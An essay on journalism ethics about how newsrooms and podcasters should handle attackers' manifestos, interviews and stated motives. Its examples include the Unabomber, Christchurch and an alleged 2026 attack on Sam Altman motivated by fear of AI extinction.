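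Many of the Unabomber's current admirers reject much of what he wrote. He wanted to bring down industrial society. Eco-fascists, who combine environmentalism with white supremacy, have made him an icon, although he called himself their adversary from prison. Kiernan Christ of Georgetown University, writing for Lawfare, also found that the far right claims him as one of its own. These readers keep his attacks on the left and his hope for a general collapse, and ignore the rest. A newspaper may print a text to help the public understand an attacker's motive, but it cannot control what other readers take from it.

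It is hard to say how much of this later influence comes from the decision to publish. The Unabomber was already famous, other publications had received the essay, and he wrote two more books in prison. Some of his admirers praise the bombs as much as the arguments. The complete text has also been useful to scholars. For example, Brett Barnett's *20 Years Later. A Look Back at the Unabomber Manifesto* analyses its rhetoric to understand violent environmentalists today. The *Post* probably made the essay somewhat more influential, but it also helped to catch a man who had another bomb ready. On that evidence the decision was right, though it is no guide to a case in which the police already have the suspect.

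### New Zealand's ban

The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 sent a 74-page text to newsrooms and the prime minister. Eight days after the attack, New Zealand's Classification Office (2019), the state censor, banned the text. The office found that it encouraged terrorism in a way likely to persuade its intended audience, justified mass murder and the killing of children, and contained some practical information that could help another attacker. Possessing or sharing a banned publication is a crime in New Zealand.

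RNZ (2019), New Zealand's public radio, reported that David Shanks, the chief censor, distinguished the ban from a ban on hate speech and preferred to call the text a "crude booklet" rather than a manifesto. His office made exceptions to the ban, giving reporters, academics and other specialists permission to use the text in their work, according to RNZ's *Accused shooter's manifesto 'crosses the line'*.

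On 1 May 2019, New Zealand's five main news organisations agreed that, when covering the trial, they would limit coverage of statements that champion white supremacist or terrorist ideology, including the manifesto, "to the extent that is compatible with the principles of open justice" (Crikey, 2019). They also agreed to blur extremist symbols in pictures and to send experienced staff, according to iMediaEthics' *Christchurch Mosque Shootings*. The NZ Media Freedom Committee (2019), which represents the senior editors, promised that their outlets would still cover the trial comprehensively.

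This agreement is a more useful model than a ban for countries whose constitutions would not allow one. The editors chose the limits themselves, published them in advance and accepted that the needs of the court came first. But the attacker pleaded guilty in March 2020, so the trial they expected never took place, and nobody knows how they would have handled days of argument over what he wrote.

The ban's effect on violence is also unknown. It did not keep the text from people abroad, and attackers in the United States, Norway, Germany and Sweden later drew on it. Shanks said after some of those attacks that censorship was only one part of an effective response. The ban might have made the text harder to find in New Zealand, but the country has too few attacks to measure any effect on violence.

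Banning a text can also draw attention to it. Partly for that reason, the Classification Office avoided ruling on manifestos from other countries for years. It banned the Norwegian attacker's text only in 2021, after an official inquiry had referred to it extensively in connection with Christchurch (Classification Office, 2021). In 2022 it acted much faster, announcing an interim ban on the Buffalo attacker's text on the day of the attack, New Zealand time (Classification Office, 2022).

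### What later attackers copied

The most detailed evidence of copying comes from *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism* (2022), by Kupper, Christensen and colleagues, including Meloy, who had criticised the decision to publish the Unabomber's essay. They compared the manifestos, online announcements, live videos and writing on equipment from ten far-right attacks in five countries between 2011 and 2022. Six of the attacks came after Christchurch, and all six attackers mentioned the Christchurch attacker in something they wrote.

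Five of the ten attackers wrote interviews with themselves, asking and answering their own questions. These are easy to compare, and the overlap grew much larger with the last one:

| Attack | Questions | Overlap with earlier self-interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2011 | 73 | The earliest of the five |
| Christchurch, March 2019 | 87 | 6 similar to Norway's, none identical |
| Poway, California, April 2019 | 20 | 2 identical to Christchurch's, 13 similar |
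| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | 23 | 17 identical or similar to earlier ones |
| Buffalo, May 2022 | 67 | 49 identical to Christchurch's, 17 with minor edits |

The Buffalo attacker plainly copied from the Christchurch manifesto. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, found that 23% of his whole manifesto matched it word for word. The studies of short-term contagion could not detect a link between the two attacks because they were more than three years apart.

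Kupper and colleagues describe a chain in which each writer adapted the text of the one before, but their own evidence fits this only in part. It better supports the idea that several attackers copied directly from one influential text. The Halle attacker decided not to publish his self-interview, so the Buffalo attacker is unlikely to have seen it. The researchers did find a question in the Buffalo text that closely resembled one in the Halle text, but two people answering the accusations they expect to face will sometimes ask themselves the same thing. A few similar questions are therefore much weaker evidence of copying than 49 identical ones, which are overwhelming evidence.

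Copying also shows only that an attacker had read the earlier text, and someone already set on killing might borrow another person's justification rather than write his own. The best evidence that a manifesto influenced a decision to attack comes from the August 2019 attack on a mosque in Bærum, Norway, by a man who left no manifesto himself. He had reportedly watched the video of the Christchurch attack, but decided to act only after reading the attacker's manifesto, eight days before his own attack. The order of events makes influence more plausible, but this is one case, and the evidence depends largely on what he told investigators.

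The study cannot show how dangerous these texts are to an ordinary reader, because the researchers selected attackers with known links to each other and had no information on people who read the same texts and did nothing. The researchers suggest that future studies compare the number of people who have seen a manifesto with the number who went on to commit violence.

Some invented numbers show why that would help. If a million people had read the Christchurch text, the six later attackers would be about one in 170,000 readers. If newspaper readers were equally likely to act, printing it in 850,000 copies of a newspaper would be followed by about five more attackers. The true figure would almost certainly be far smaller, because most of the six found the text on far-right forums where users were already praising the killer. Nobody knows how much smaller, and the figure should also exclude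 readers who would have attacked anyway.

Newspapers' role in spreading the way attackers present themselves is clearer than their role in spreading attackers' beliefs. Kupper and colleagues note that mainstream media have readily reprinted attackers' self-interviews, often without checking the facts in them. The format lets an attacker who is dead or in prison answer the press, with questions that suit him. Others can copy the staging without taking much from any text. *A Domestic Mimetic Chain*, a 2026 study of school violence in Italy, describes a 12-year-old who attacked a teacher while wearing a helmet covered in references to an online community fascinated by killers, and filmed the attack for a planned broadcast.

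### Different contents need different treatment

Most manifestos combine several kinds of material, which differ in how much the public needs them and how much they could help another attacker. Newsrooms often consider only whether to print or suppress the whole text, but they can also quote it, paraphrase it, print parts with corrections alongside, or leave the original to researchers.

The stated motive is the part of a manifesto that the public has the strongest claim to know, and a paraphrase is usually enough. A short quotation is better when people dispute what the attacker meant, since a careless or hostile summary can distort it. But attackers also use their accounts of their own reasons to promote themselves. The Classification Office found that the Norwegian attacker's life story seemed to contain inventions and exaggerations that flattered him. Reporters should therefore check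 the stated motive against evidence from police, relatives and court records, and leave it out if they can't.

If a manifesto's argument rests on a false claim, such as far-right attackers' claim that elites are deliberately replacing white populations, readers may need a correction. A journalist can describe the claim in one sentence and spend the rest of the paragraph on the facts. Reprinting the whole argument with notes distributes it just as widely as reprinting it without them, and readers can skip the notes. In *An Ethics Report Card*, Subramaniam Vincent, who directs journalism ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, advises reporters not to accept attackers' framing.

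The argument about extinction risk needs different handling, because people who oppose violence make much the same argument and usually make it better. Readers who want to understand it can read one of them instead. Treating an attacker as its spokesman gives him authority he has not earned and makes the argument look like an attacker's idea.

**The call to act.** People need to know that a manifesto urges others to attack, but not the wording, because the call itself affects how seriously the authorities should take the threat and possibly what charges they bring. Quoting only a few lines offers little protection, because the attacker in Poway singled out a few lines of the Christchurch text as its most powerful words. An editor looking for a striking quotation might well choose the same ones, since lines that move a sympathiser also attract other readers. Corrections cannot counter a call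 to act either, because it contains no factual claim to correct.

No newsroom should publish names or addresses from a manifesto's list of targets. It can report that the list exists and what sort of people are on it, which warns the industry concerned without identifying anyone. A journalist who obtains an unredacted copy should check that the police have warned everyone on it. Scholars rarely need the addresses, so an archive could remove them before giving anyone access.

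Attackers include some material in a manifesto only so that the press will reproduce it. The Norwegian attacker ended his with glamorous photographs of himself that he hoped the media would use. Titles, slogans, symbols and self-interviews serve a similar purpose. Reporters can mention that an attacker prepared publicity material, which reveals something about him, without using it. Readers lose almost nothing if reporters also leave out the title and call the text "the document".

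There is little reason to publish a manifesto in full once a suspect is in custody. Researchers still need complete texts, because summaries are not enough to study copying. Kupper and colleagues worked partly from documents that were never public, and kept the material on a single laptop. The ICCT article leaves out links to the extremist material it quotes, and readers who need the material are asked to contact the researchers. Newsrooms could easily adopt the same rule.

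Restricted access has drawbacks too. Whoever decides who counts as a researcher may favour established universities over independent or foreign scholars. Other people cannot check findings based on a text they are not allowed to read. Restriction also achieves little if the resulting paper reprints the material. Kupper and colleagues' article, which is free to read online, quotes dozens of passages from the attackers' writings, including calls for others to act. Specialist journals have few readers, but these include the people most interested in the subject, whether their motives are good or bad.

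### The April 2026 document

Federal prosecutors published parts of the document before most reporters could decide whether to do so. The U.S. Attorney's Office's press release announcing the charges gave the document's title, described its call to kill AI executives and investors, and quoted from a letter addressed to Altman. The office attached the criminal complaint and several pictures of the alleged attack. It described the list of names and addresses without reproducing it. The complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, although both confirmed that they were the targets, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

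The Journal (2026), an Irish news site, repeated the document's title and three-part structure. Fortune put the FBI's description of the accused's views in quotation marks, and a hurried reader could mistake the FBI's words for the accused's. Reporters can avoid this without adding length by writing "an FBI agent described the document as opposing AI".

Quotations also change as people repeat them. In May 2026 Lubrano quoted a sentence in which the accused allegedly explained why he had acted himself. Five weeks later, in *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano quoted the same sentence in noticeably different words, so at most one version can be exact. The meaning is roughly the same in both, but the wording could matter a great deal in a trial about what the accused intended. A careful paraphrase would have been more accurate than a wrong quotation, and would not have passed on the accused's appeal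 to others.

Because the complaint is a public record, American journalists can generally report its contents legally if they do so accurately. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a broadcaster for reporting a rape victim's name taken from public court records. Some newsrooms withhold such names anyway, because they recognise that publishing something can be legal and still be a bad idea.

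The complaint is sworn evidence that officers found the document on the accused, but no court has yet ruled on who wrote it or what it proves. The agent chose the excerpts to show probable cause. Any passages that showed confusion or delusion would not have served that purpose, but they might matter greatly to a defence based on psychosis. A reporter who quotes only these excerpts is quoting the prosecution's selection, and should tell readers so and ask the defence what is missing.

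Very few people download court documents, so a passage in a filing may still be little known. A national outlet that reprints it takes it from a few thousand readers to perhaps several million, and puts it in search results under a more familiar name. Linking to the complaint is still useful because it lets readers check the reporting against the source. The complaint contains only excerpts, so in a story about the charges the link is probably worth the small risk, but a link to the full manifesto would not be.

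The balance could change at a trial. If the lawyers dispute whether one sentence shows intent to kill or is a symptom of illness, a court reporter should quote it with both sides' explanations, because the public could not judge the verdict without it. New Zealand's editors allowed for this when they made their limits subject to open justice. The reporter would still have no reason to put the manifesto's title in a headline, or to print its appeal to join the movement or its list of targets.

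The accused's former college allegedly received a version of the manifesto by email, so the complaint is not the only possible source. A newsroom that obtained a copy could check the government's account against it and report any significant difference in its own words, which would help readers and perhaps the defence. Podcasters and AI safety researchers seldom have such a reason to use the document. They can discuss the allegations using the court's description, and they can disagree with the manifesto without reading it aloud. The accused's recorded conversations before the attack are a separate matter, because other people helped to produce that record.

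### Would secrecy make it more powerful?

The usual objection to withholding a manifesto is that the text acquires a mystique. People who cannot read it may suppose that it is more persuasive than it is, or that the authorities are hiding an embarrassing truth. Vincent noted that when someone began typing a search for the El Paso attacker's manifesto, Google suggested adding "pdf", evidently because many people were looking for a copy.

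The objection has some force when the public gets no explanation. After a shooter killed six people at a Nashville school in 2023, police spoke of a manifesto and then kept the writings secret through a long legal dispute. Commentators accused officials of concealing the motive, and pages leaked online that November. Kupper and colleagues discuss the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, for which investigators never found a clear motive, and suggest that such a mystery may prolong interest in a case.

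The New Zealand evidence is less clear. A film called *The Three Faced Terrorist* later spread disinformation about the Christchurch attack, and the Classification Office banned that too. A ban does not prevent conspiracy theories, then, but nothing suggests that banning the manifesto led to the film. False theories about the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting flourished even though the police released thousands of pages of evidence. The Unabomber's essay has been freely available since 1995, and his admirers still treat him as a prophet.

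Readers have less reason for suspicion when they know what is missing and why. A newsroom can say that it has read the document, summarise it, list what it left out and explain each omission. It can also ask an outside expert, preferably one with no stake in the argument, to read the original and confirm that the summary is fair. If the newsroom has read only the complaint, it should say so. Readers may still distrust the newsroom, but they will have a specific claim to check when the document comes up in court.

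The central fear in the April 2026 document, that AI could cause human extinction, is also already discussed in books, scientific papers and statements by the heads of AI companies. If readers suspect the press of suppressing the case for extinction risk, a link to one of these would answer them better than a copy of the accused's text. Editors would mainly be withholding the appeal for violence and other people's addresses, and they can say so openly.

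## Should journalists and podcasters interview attackers or people who talk of attacking?

About ten weeks before the April 2026 attack, the man accused of it gave a recorded interview to Andy Mills. Mills hosts The Last Invention, a podcast from the small company Longview about the race to build advanced AI. He and his colleagues had to make two decisions that newsrooms seldom face in the same case: in January, whether what the man told them was serious enough to pass on, and in April, whether to broadcast his voice.

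### What he was asked

According to an account Longview published in the week of the charges, the producers found him on Discord, a chat platform. He was posting under a pseudonym and had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. One of the reporters privately messaged him to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in doing to some technology executives what the killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive had done. The producers then asked him for an interview, were surprised when he agreed, and recorded it remotely in late January, when he was 19.

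They released a 20-minute edited version on 16 April, six days after the attack. In The Last Invention's *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), Mills gives him a false name, with his consent, and asks about his life. He describes a suburban childhood spent largely online and a move from conservative videos to supporting Bernie Sanders. He then came across videos arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and thought that nobody on the other side answered their main points. He talked about it so much at home that his mother suggested he join an organisation.

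Mills asked what people should do about the danger, and his interviewee proposed regulation, such as a cap on new data centres. Mills then said he was working on a story about political violence, and asked what people should be willing to do if lawmakers would not act. The interviewee answered that protest and spreading information had to come long before anyone considered violence. Mills asked whether people would have to stop extinction by any means necessary if the industry did not change course. After a long pause, the interviewee declined to comment.

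He played down the private message as provocation that nobody should take literally. When Mills asked whether it would be wise for someone to kill Altman, he said no, because one person could do little against people with unlimited resources. That is only a practical objection, and a person who rejects murder because it would not work may change his mind if he comes to think it would. Mills invited a practical answer by asking whether killing would be wise, and nobody in the episode asks whether it would be wrong.

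The published versions of the interview differ in small ways. According to Longview's post, he also told Mills that he disagreed with the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive but found it interesting that so many people had excused it. The episode omits this answer, which may be his most revealing because it suggests that he had noticed the public approval. The Independent (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, quoted him listing podcasts like this one among the peaceful methods to try first, but the same sentence in the episode doesn't mention podcasts. In the post, his remark that few people would really do it answers a question about whether many others wanted violence, while in the episode it comes straight after his answer about killing Altman. None of these edits reverses his meaning, but a listener cannot always tell which question he was answering.

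In the episode, Mills explains the decision to air the interview by citing the attack and growing threats against AI developers and lawmakers who vote on data centres. In the post, he also invites people to judge the man's mental state in January for themselves, and says he found him earnest and cogent.

Neither the post nor the episode mentions whether anyone contacted the police, OpenAI or the man's family after the private message or the interview. Mills wrote a longer version, *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), for the online magazine the Free Press. As of early December 2026, no later statement from Longview about this is easy to find, nor is any published criticism of how the producers handled it. The producers' silence does not show that they did nothing. They might have taken advice in January, and they may now be potential witnesses with good reason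 to keep quiet.

### Two servers, two sets of moderators

News reports connect the accused with both Stop AI and PauseAI, and two separate episodes are easy to confuse. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, a CNN story by Duffy, describes them side by side. The accused asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and the podcast's producers found him there. The messages that PauseAI's moderators dealt with were on PauseAI's own server.

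The PauseAI episode came first. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that he posted a message there on 3 December 2025 saying that time was short and people needed to act. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirms that he received a warning. CNN reported that he had also posted there in the weeks before the attack, but the only message with a published date was posted more than four months before it.

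According to CNN, the exchange on Stop AI's forum took place early in 2026. Stop AI says he introduced himself, asked his question, received a firm yes and never posted there again. The interview was in late January, so the exchange was probably that month.

The podcast blurs the two groups. Just after he says he joined PauseAI, the episode plays a recording of protesters chanting "Stop AI" and demanding that OpenAI shut down. A listener could easily assume he was among them. PauseAI says he never attended its events or took part in its campaigns.

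Both sets of moderators enforced a sensible rule, and it is hard to say they should have called the police based on what they saw. The December message could have been a call to protest, and the question about a ban contained no threat. But a rule against violent talk mainly protects the forum, and someone who obeys it may take the conversation somewhere else. He did so within weeks, when he told a reporter in a private message what he would not post in public.

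A moderator could have written to him privately to ask why he wanted to know and whether he was all right. Volunteers can't do that for every odd remark, but a new member whose first question is about discussing violence is unusual enough to deserve a personal reply as well as a reminder of the rules. Groups that discuss extinction risk could also agree in advance who takes over when a moderator is worried, and keep a private record of warnings. The two groups share a subject and some of their audience, but there is no public sign that either knew about the other's exchange with him.

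According to PauseAI's statement, a moderator began deleting the suspect's messages after the attack, as the group normally does when it bans someone, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them. A moderator who bans someone over possible violence should save the messages first. Fortune reported that Discord also banned his account, citing "off-platform behavior", but he was already in jail by then.

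### How much does a leak predict?

Threat assessment means judging whether someone who has alarmed other people is moving towards violence. Its practitioners pay close attention to leakage, which occurs when an attacker tells someone else about the intention before acting. Leakage is common. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 school attacks between 1974 and 2000, and found that in 81% of them at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning the attack. Only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. *Bombing Alone* (2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, found that in 64% of cases the attacker had told family or friends of an intention to take part in terrorism.

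People who notice warning signs often don't tell the police. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters found that 56% had revealed their intent to others before attacking. When people noticed worrying behaviour of any kind, someone told the police in only 41% of cases. More often, people spoke to the future attacker about it or did nothing.

These studies all look back at people who attacked, so they show what share of attackers leaked their plans beforehand. A reporter who receives a worrying message needs to know what share of the people who say such things go on to attack. Nobody knows that share for threats against AI companies, but it must be tiny, given how common violent jokes about executives are online.

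A private conversation could help identify which people are more likely to attack, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10,000 people a year write half-seriously online about killing a technology executive, and that three of them later try. Each person then has about a one in 3,300 chance of trying, and no police force could investigate them all. Suppose also that 500 of them would repeat the idea privately to a reporter and then refuse, in a recorded interview, to rule out violence, and that two of the three attackers are among those 500. Each person in this smaller group has a one in 250 chance of trying.

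A one in 250 chance of attempted murder is far higher than most people would accept for themselves, but it still means that 498 of the 500 would never hurt anyone. Reporting all of them would send police to the homes of people who had only talked, some of them ill, and these visits can go badly. It would also discourage people with frightening ideas from speaking to reporters, who might be the only people to argue with them.

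To judge how likely an attack is, threat assessors look for a particular target, a date, access to weapons, and steps such as research or travel. They also ask whether the person has suffered a recent loss or is getting worse. The published material from January includes a class of target, a known killing as a model, a refusal to rule out violence and a partial retraction, but no date, weapon or travel. Prosecutors say he planned the April attack for weeks, so there may have been no plan to discover in January.

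The decision to call the police about a threat to OpenAI in November 2025 was easier because the callers had specific details. According to Goldman, they said a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and murder people. WIRED reported that a police radio recording named him and suggested he might have bought weapons. OpenAI sent its staff three pictures of him. Given what they had heard, the callers were right to contact the police.

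In June 2025, OpenAI employees flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who wrote about gun violence, and about a dozen staff reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities. Fortune reported that the company closed the account but did not alert them, because it judged that the messages fell short of its criteria for an imminent threat. Months later the account's owner became the suspect in a mass shooting in a Canadian town, and Altman wrote the town a letter of apology.

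The OpenAI case shows the risk of using imminence as the only test. In the FBI's study, 77% of the shooters had spent a week or more planning, so an attacker may reveal their intentions well before an attack is imminent. A test that considers both seriousness and imminence would also allow a response to a grave but distant threat, as long as the response is milder than calling the emergency services.

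### What the law and newsroom rules require

American journalists generally have no legal duty to report that someone might commit a crime. The best-known duty to act on a threat applies to therapists. In 1969 a patient at a University of California clinic told his psychologist he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The state legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against victims they could reasonably identify.

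On the published evidence, even a therapist might not have had that duty in January. "Some executives" is a large group, and when Mills named one, the interviewee said that killing that executive would not be wise. The comparison is still useful because therapists depend on confidentiality at least as much as reporters do, and California decided that a clear threat to an identifiable person outweighs it.

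British law goes further. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, anyone who knows or believes they have information that might help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence by failing to disclose it without a reasonable excuse. The act has no special exemption for journalists. A British podcaster who received the same private message would need legal advice that day.

Shield laws, which protect reporters' sources, also leave open whether a journalist should warn anyone. California's lets a journalist refuse a demand for unpublished material without being held in contempt, but doesn't forbid volunteering a warning. A promise of confidentiality can create a separate obligation. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a source may sue a newspaper that breaks such a promise. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics, members should weigh the public's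 need for information against potential harm, but the code sets no threshold for warning anyone.

Reporters can avoid much of the conflict by setting the limit on confidentiality before the interview. Academic researchers who interview people about crime routinely tell them that confidentiality ends where someone's life is in danger, and a podcaster can say the same in one sentence. Some people will then refuse to talk or say less, which is a real drawback, but those who go ahead can't claim that the reporter betrayed them.

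Without calling the police, a reporter can also ask the person directly whether he has a plan or a weapon, who else knows, and whether he has seen a doctor. The reporter can also describe the case to a threat-assessment specialist without giving the name, which breaks no confidence. If the specialist is worried, it may be better to call the family before the police, unless the danger is immediate. The accused's parents later said they had been concerned about him and were seeking treatment, so in this case a call might have reached people already trying to help. It might also have led him to stop talking to everybody.

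Longview probably had more to go on than either group of moderators. Its producers had the private message and a long conversation, and they seem to have known who the man was, since Mills says on the episode that he recognised him when the authorities released a name. Critics can fairly judge only what is public. The message was serious enough to justify seeking outside advice, and listeners who heard the interview in April deserved to know whether the producers had sought any.

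### Should anyone air the recording afterwards?

Once the police had made an arrest, secrecy could no longer prevent the attack, and Mills believed the producers had the only recorded interview with the accused. Most of what the public knows about how attackers think comes from their manifestos or from investigators. A conversation recorded before an attack, with someone else choosing the questions, is in some ways better evidence than either. The accused did not know that he would be famous, and he described his doubts as well as his beliefs.

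The interview is useful as a record of him proposing regulation first and protest second. Threat assessors could study the pause before he refuses to answer, and the interview might help parents recognise a teenager who can talk about nothing else. It might also help the defence argue that a person who called an attack pointless in January had changed drastically by April.

The interview also gave Mills a chance to challenge the man. Mills raised one common objection, that nobody voted on the printing press or the light bulb, and the man replied by talking about inventions that might kill everyone. Mills did not challenge the inference that the danger justifies violence. Interviewers should press hardest on that inference, because otherwise sympathetic listeners hear the reasoning without a rebuttal. Some strong arguments against it don't depend on any view about AI. For example, a killing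 would not stop a company with thousands of employees, and it would discredit everyone who argues for caution.

One argument against airing the episode is that the accused comes across as polite, young and uncertain, so listeners who share his fear may identify with him more readily than they would from reading the document police found on him. He allegedly wanted to spread a message, and the episode put his explanation of it on Apple, Spotify and YouTube within a week. It also included passages read aloud from the document.

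The episode could also affect the trial. Mills invites listeners to judge the man's mental state in January, which bears on one of the main issues in the case, but an edited conversation is poor evidence of it. The defence claims he was psychotic in April, and he began seeing a psychiatrist only after the recording. A potential juror who has heard the 19-year-old speak cogently may find that claim harder to believe, although someone can be lucid in January and psychotic ten weeks later. The episode's title also calls him Altman's attacker, although no court had decided that he was. In Britain, broadcasting the episode at that stage would have risked prosecution under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, which restricts prejudicial publication once someone is under arrest. American law gives publishers much more freedom.

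He had agreed to speak under a false name. Once the authorities had named him, keeping it would have protected him little. But the episode linked his real name to statements about violence he had made under the false one, and neither the episode nor the post mentions whether Longview asked him or his lawyer first. His parents did not respond to an interview request. A newsroom that grants a pseudonym should agree beforehand on what happens if the source is arrested.

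Farrier (2026), a journalist who runs the newsletter Webworm, handled a similar decision differently in *I Interview The Man Indicted For Allegedly Threatening To Kill Donald Trump*. He spoke to the man in May, the day after the FBI raided the man's home, and published the interview in September, after the man's arrest. He put it behind a paywall, which kept the audience small, declined to comment on what the man had said, and asked readers to keep their own comments general. Declining to comment was probably fairer to the accused than speculating about his state of mind, but it left the man's claims uncorrected, and Farrier still used the interview's headline to sell subscriptions.

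Established broadcasters usually don't leave the decision to the person who got the interview. The BBC's editorial guidelines require producers to consult its head of editorial policy before they approach anyone responsible for an act of terror to take part in a programme. The rule allows such interviews, but it ensures that someone less excited about the exclusive asks what purpose the interview would serve. A small podcast has no head of editorial policy, but its host can ask an experienced editor elsewhere.

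Whitney Phillips, an American media scholar, gave more detailed advice in *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), a guide to reporting on extremists that draws on interviews with journalists. Phillips asks reporters to consider whether a story has already spread beyond the community where it began, because earlier coverage can itself spread it. By that test, airing the interview in January would have been a mistake, since it would have introduced an unknown young man's views on violence to a large audience. By 16 April the story had already spread widely. Phillips also advises reporters to leave out irrelevant personal details and to pay attention to the people whom extremists harm. The episode includes news clips and an FBI statement, but no interview with anyone the attack put in danger.

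There is too little research on interviews to say which of these considerations should take priority. Nobody appears to have compared what happens after attacks when broadcasters air an interview and when they don't.

### What a podcast adds

*The Humanizing Voice* (2017), by the psychologists Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley, tested how people respond to hearing or reading opinions they disagree with, on subjects such as abortion and war. Listeners thought the speakers more thoughtful and more fully human than readers of the same words did. Hearing someone accused of attempted murder would therefore make it easier to understand him, but also easier to take his side. The experiments did not involve violent people, so we can only guess how strongly the effect applies to them.

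A podcast host could read out a summary of an accused man's answers instead of playing his voice, and listeners would lose his tone but little of the substance. From 1988 to 1994, the British government barred broadcasters from carrying the voices, but not the words, of representatives of Sinn Féin and other groups linked with violence in Northern Ireland. Broadcasters hired actors to read the words over the pictures, and the ban was ridiculed. It was a clumsy legal restriction on a political party, whereas a host who chose to summarize an interview would be making an ordinary editorial choice.

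Podcasts tend to run long and be lightly edited, which can leave a guest's claims unchallenged for an hour. The Last Invention, by contrast, cut a longer interview to 20 minutes and mixed it with news reports and archive clips of well-known people warning about extinction. The resulting story of how a young man came to violence suggests a cause before any court has heard the evidence. A full transcript would have let listeners check the edit, but it would also have spread more of his words. Longview could instead have given the complete recording to both legal teams and to researchers.

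Other outlets then shortened the interview further. The Wall Street Journal reviewed screenshots of his messages to the producers, according to Dorgan (2026) of Fox News. Several newsrooms led with his remark about repeating the UnitedHealthcare killing, which came from the private message rather than the interview, and reported his later retreat from it further down. Producers who release such material should expect others to quote its most striking phrase without the context, which is a reason to paraphrase it themselves.

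After the credits, a co-founder of Longview explains that the company depends on advertisers and listeners, and the episode ends with a promotion for a clothing brand. Advertising pays for a great deal of good journalism, but a company can easily drop it from one episode, and doing so here would have removed a reason to suspect that the interview ran because it would sell.

A host who covers extinction risk is more likely than most journalists to hear from someone who talks of attacking, because frightened listeners write to people whose voices they know. Many of those listeners want reassurance or an argument, and it is kind to answer them. If one of them mentions killing, the host should not consider interviewing that person until someone qualified has looked at the message. A recorded interview can wait a month, and by then the host may know whether the person needs medical help more than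 an interview.

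## How should the motive and the wider trend be described?

Reporters often treat the reasons an attacker gives in interviews or a manifesto as the explanation of the attack, then combine several such explanations into a trend. Either step can mislead readers about who is dangerous and why.

### A stated motive is not a cause

A stated motive is the reason a person gives for an act. A cause is something without which the act would probably not have happened. A stated motive can be sincere and still leave out most of the causes. It can also be an excuse for something the person already wanted to do.

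Prosecutors allege that the man accused of the April 2026 attack acted because he feared extinction. Thousands of people share that fear and have never attacked anyone, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Acute mental illness, a life spent mostly online and admiration for the killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive are other possible causes, but all are far more common than attacks on AI executives, so none of them is a full explanation either. Perhaps several of these had to come together, and removing any one would have prevented the attack. In that case the fear and the illness both caused it, and a headline that mentioned only one would mislead.

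Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Cites Mental Crisis in Altman Case* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the motive. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, said the accused tried to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI, and pointed to the accused's writings. The accused's lawyers said he was in an acute mental health crisis. Both sides have a case to win, and a trial may not settle the question, because prosecutors have to prove that he intended to kill but not why.

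Some outlets settled on a cause much earlier. Within days of the attack, The Decoder ran a headline saying the man who firebombed Altman's home was "likely driven by" fear of extinction. The headline treats his guilt as settled and calls a cause likely before anyone had investigated it. At about the same time, ABC News reported that investigators did not know whether they were dealing with a mental health incident, an employee's grudge or domestic terrorism (Shapiro, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*).

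Researchers also overstate causes. Lubrano states as fact that the UnitedHealthcare killing influenced the man accused of attacking Altman. The public evidence for this is a private message from January, which the accused later dismissed as provocation. Lubrano's June article presents the message as an open call for violence during a podcast interview, but Longview reports that he sent it before the interview and backed away from it once the recording started.

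Reporters can avoid these mistakes in one sentence. For example, they could write that prosecutors say he wrote about human extinction, that his lawyer says he was in acute psychosis, and that no court has decided what part either played. On the first day, they can write even less. On 13 April, Fox News (2026) simply told readers that police had not released a possible motive.

### Reporting a claim of psychosis

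The defence first spoke of a mental health crisis, in April, and only later of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding beliefs that no evidence can shift. News organisations handled the April claim differently. The Associated Press story by Rodriguez (2026), *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*, attributed it to the lawyer in the headline. The New Zealand broadcaster 1News published the agency's reporting as *Suspect of OpenAI CEO's home attack was in 'mental health crisis'* (2026), a headline that left out the lawyer and presented the defence's claim as fact. Bloomberg Government attributed the claim to the defence but called the man "Attacker", which implied that he was guilty.

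A fair report also includes the other side's reply. In KTVU's *Suspect in Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home*, Jenkins responds that the public defender did not seem to have read the evidence. The same story reports the defence's statement that the accused is autistic. Reporters should describe autism separately from the crisis, because autism is a lifelong developmental condition, not a form of psychosis. If a story puts the two in one sentence, readers may conclude that autism helps explain the attack, which nobody has offered evidence for.

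People with psychosis are somewhat more likely than others to be violent, but they commit a small share of all violence. In *The Population Impact of Severe Mental Illness on Violent Crime*, Seena Fazel and Martin Grann (2006) linked Swedish hospital records with criminal convictions over 13 years. About 7% of patients with severe mental illness had a conviction for violence, compared with about 2% of the general population. The researchers attributed about 5% of the country's violent crime to these patients. An American estimate based on surveys from the 1980s was about 4%. These figures may exaggerate the effect of illness, because people with psychosis are more likely to misuse alcohol and drugs, which also increase the risk of violence.

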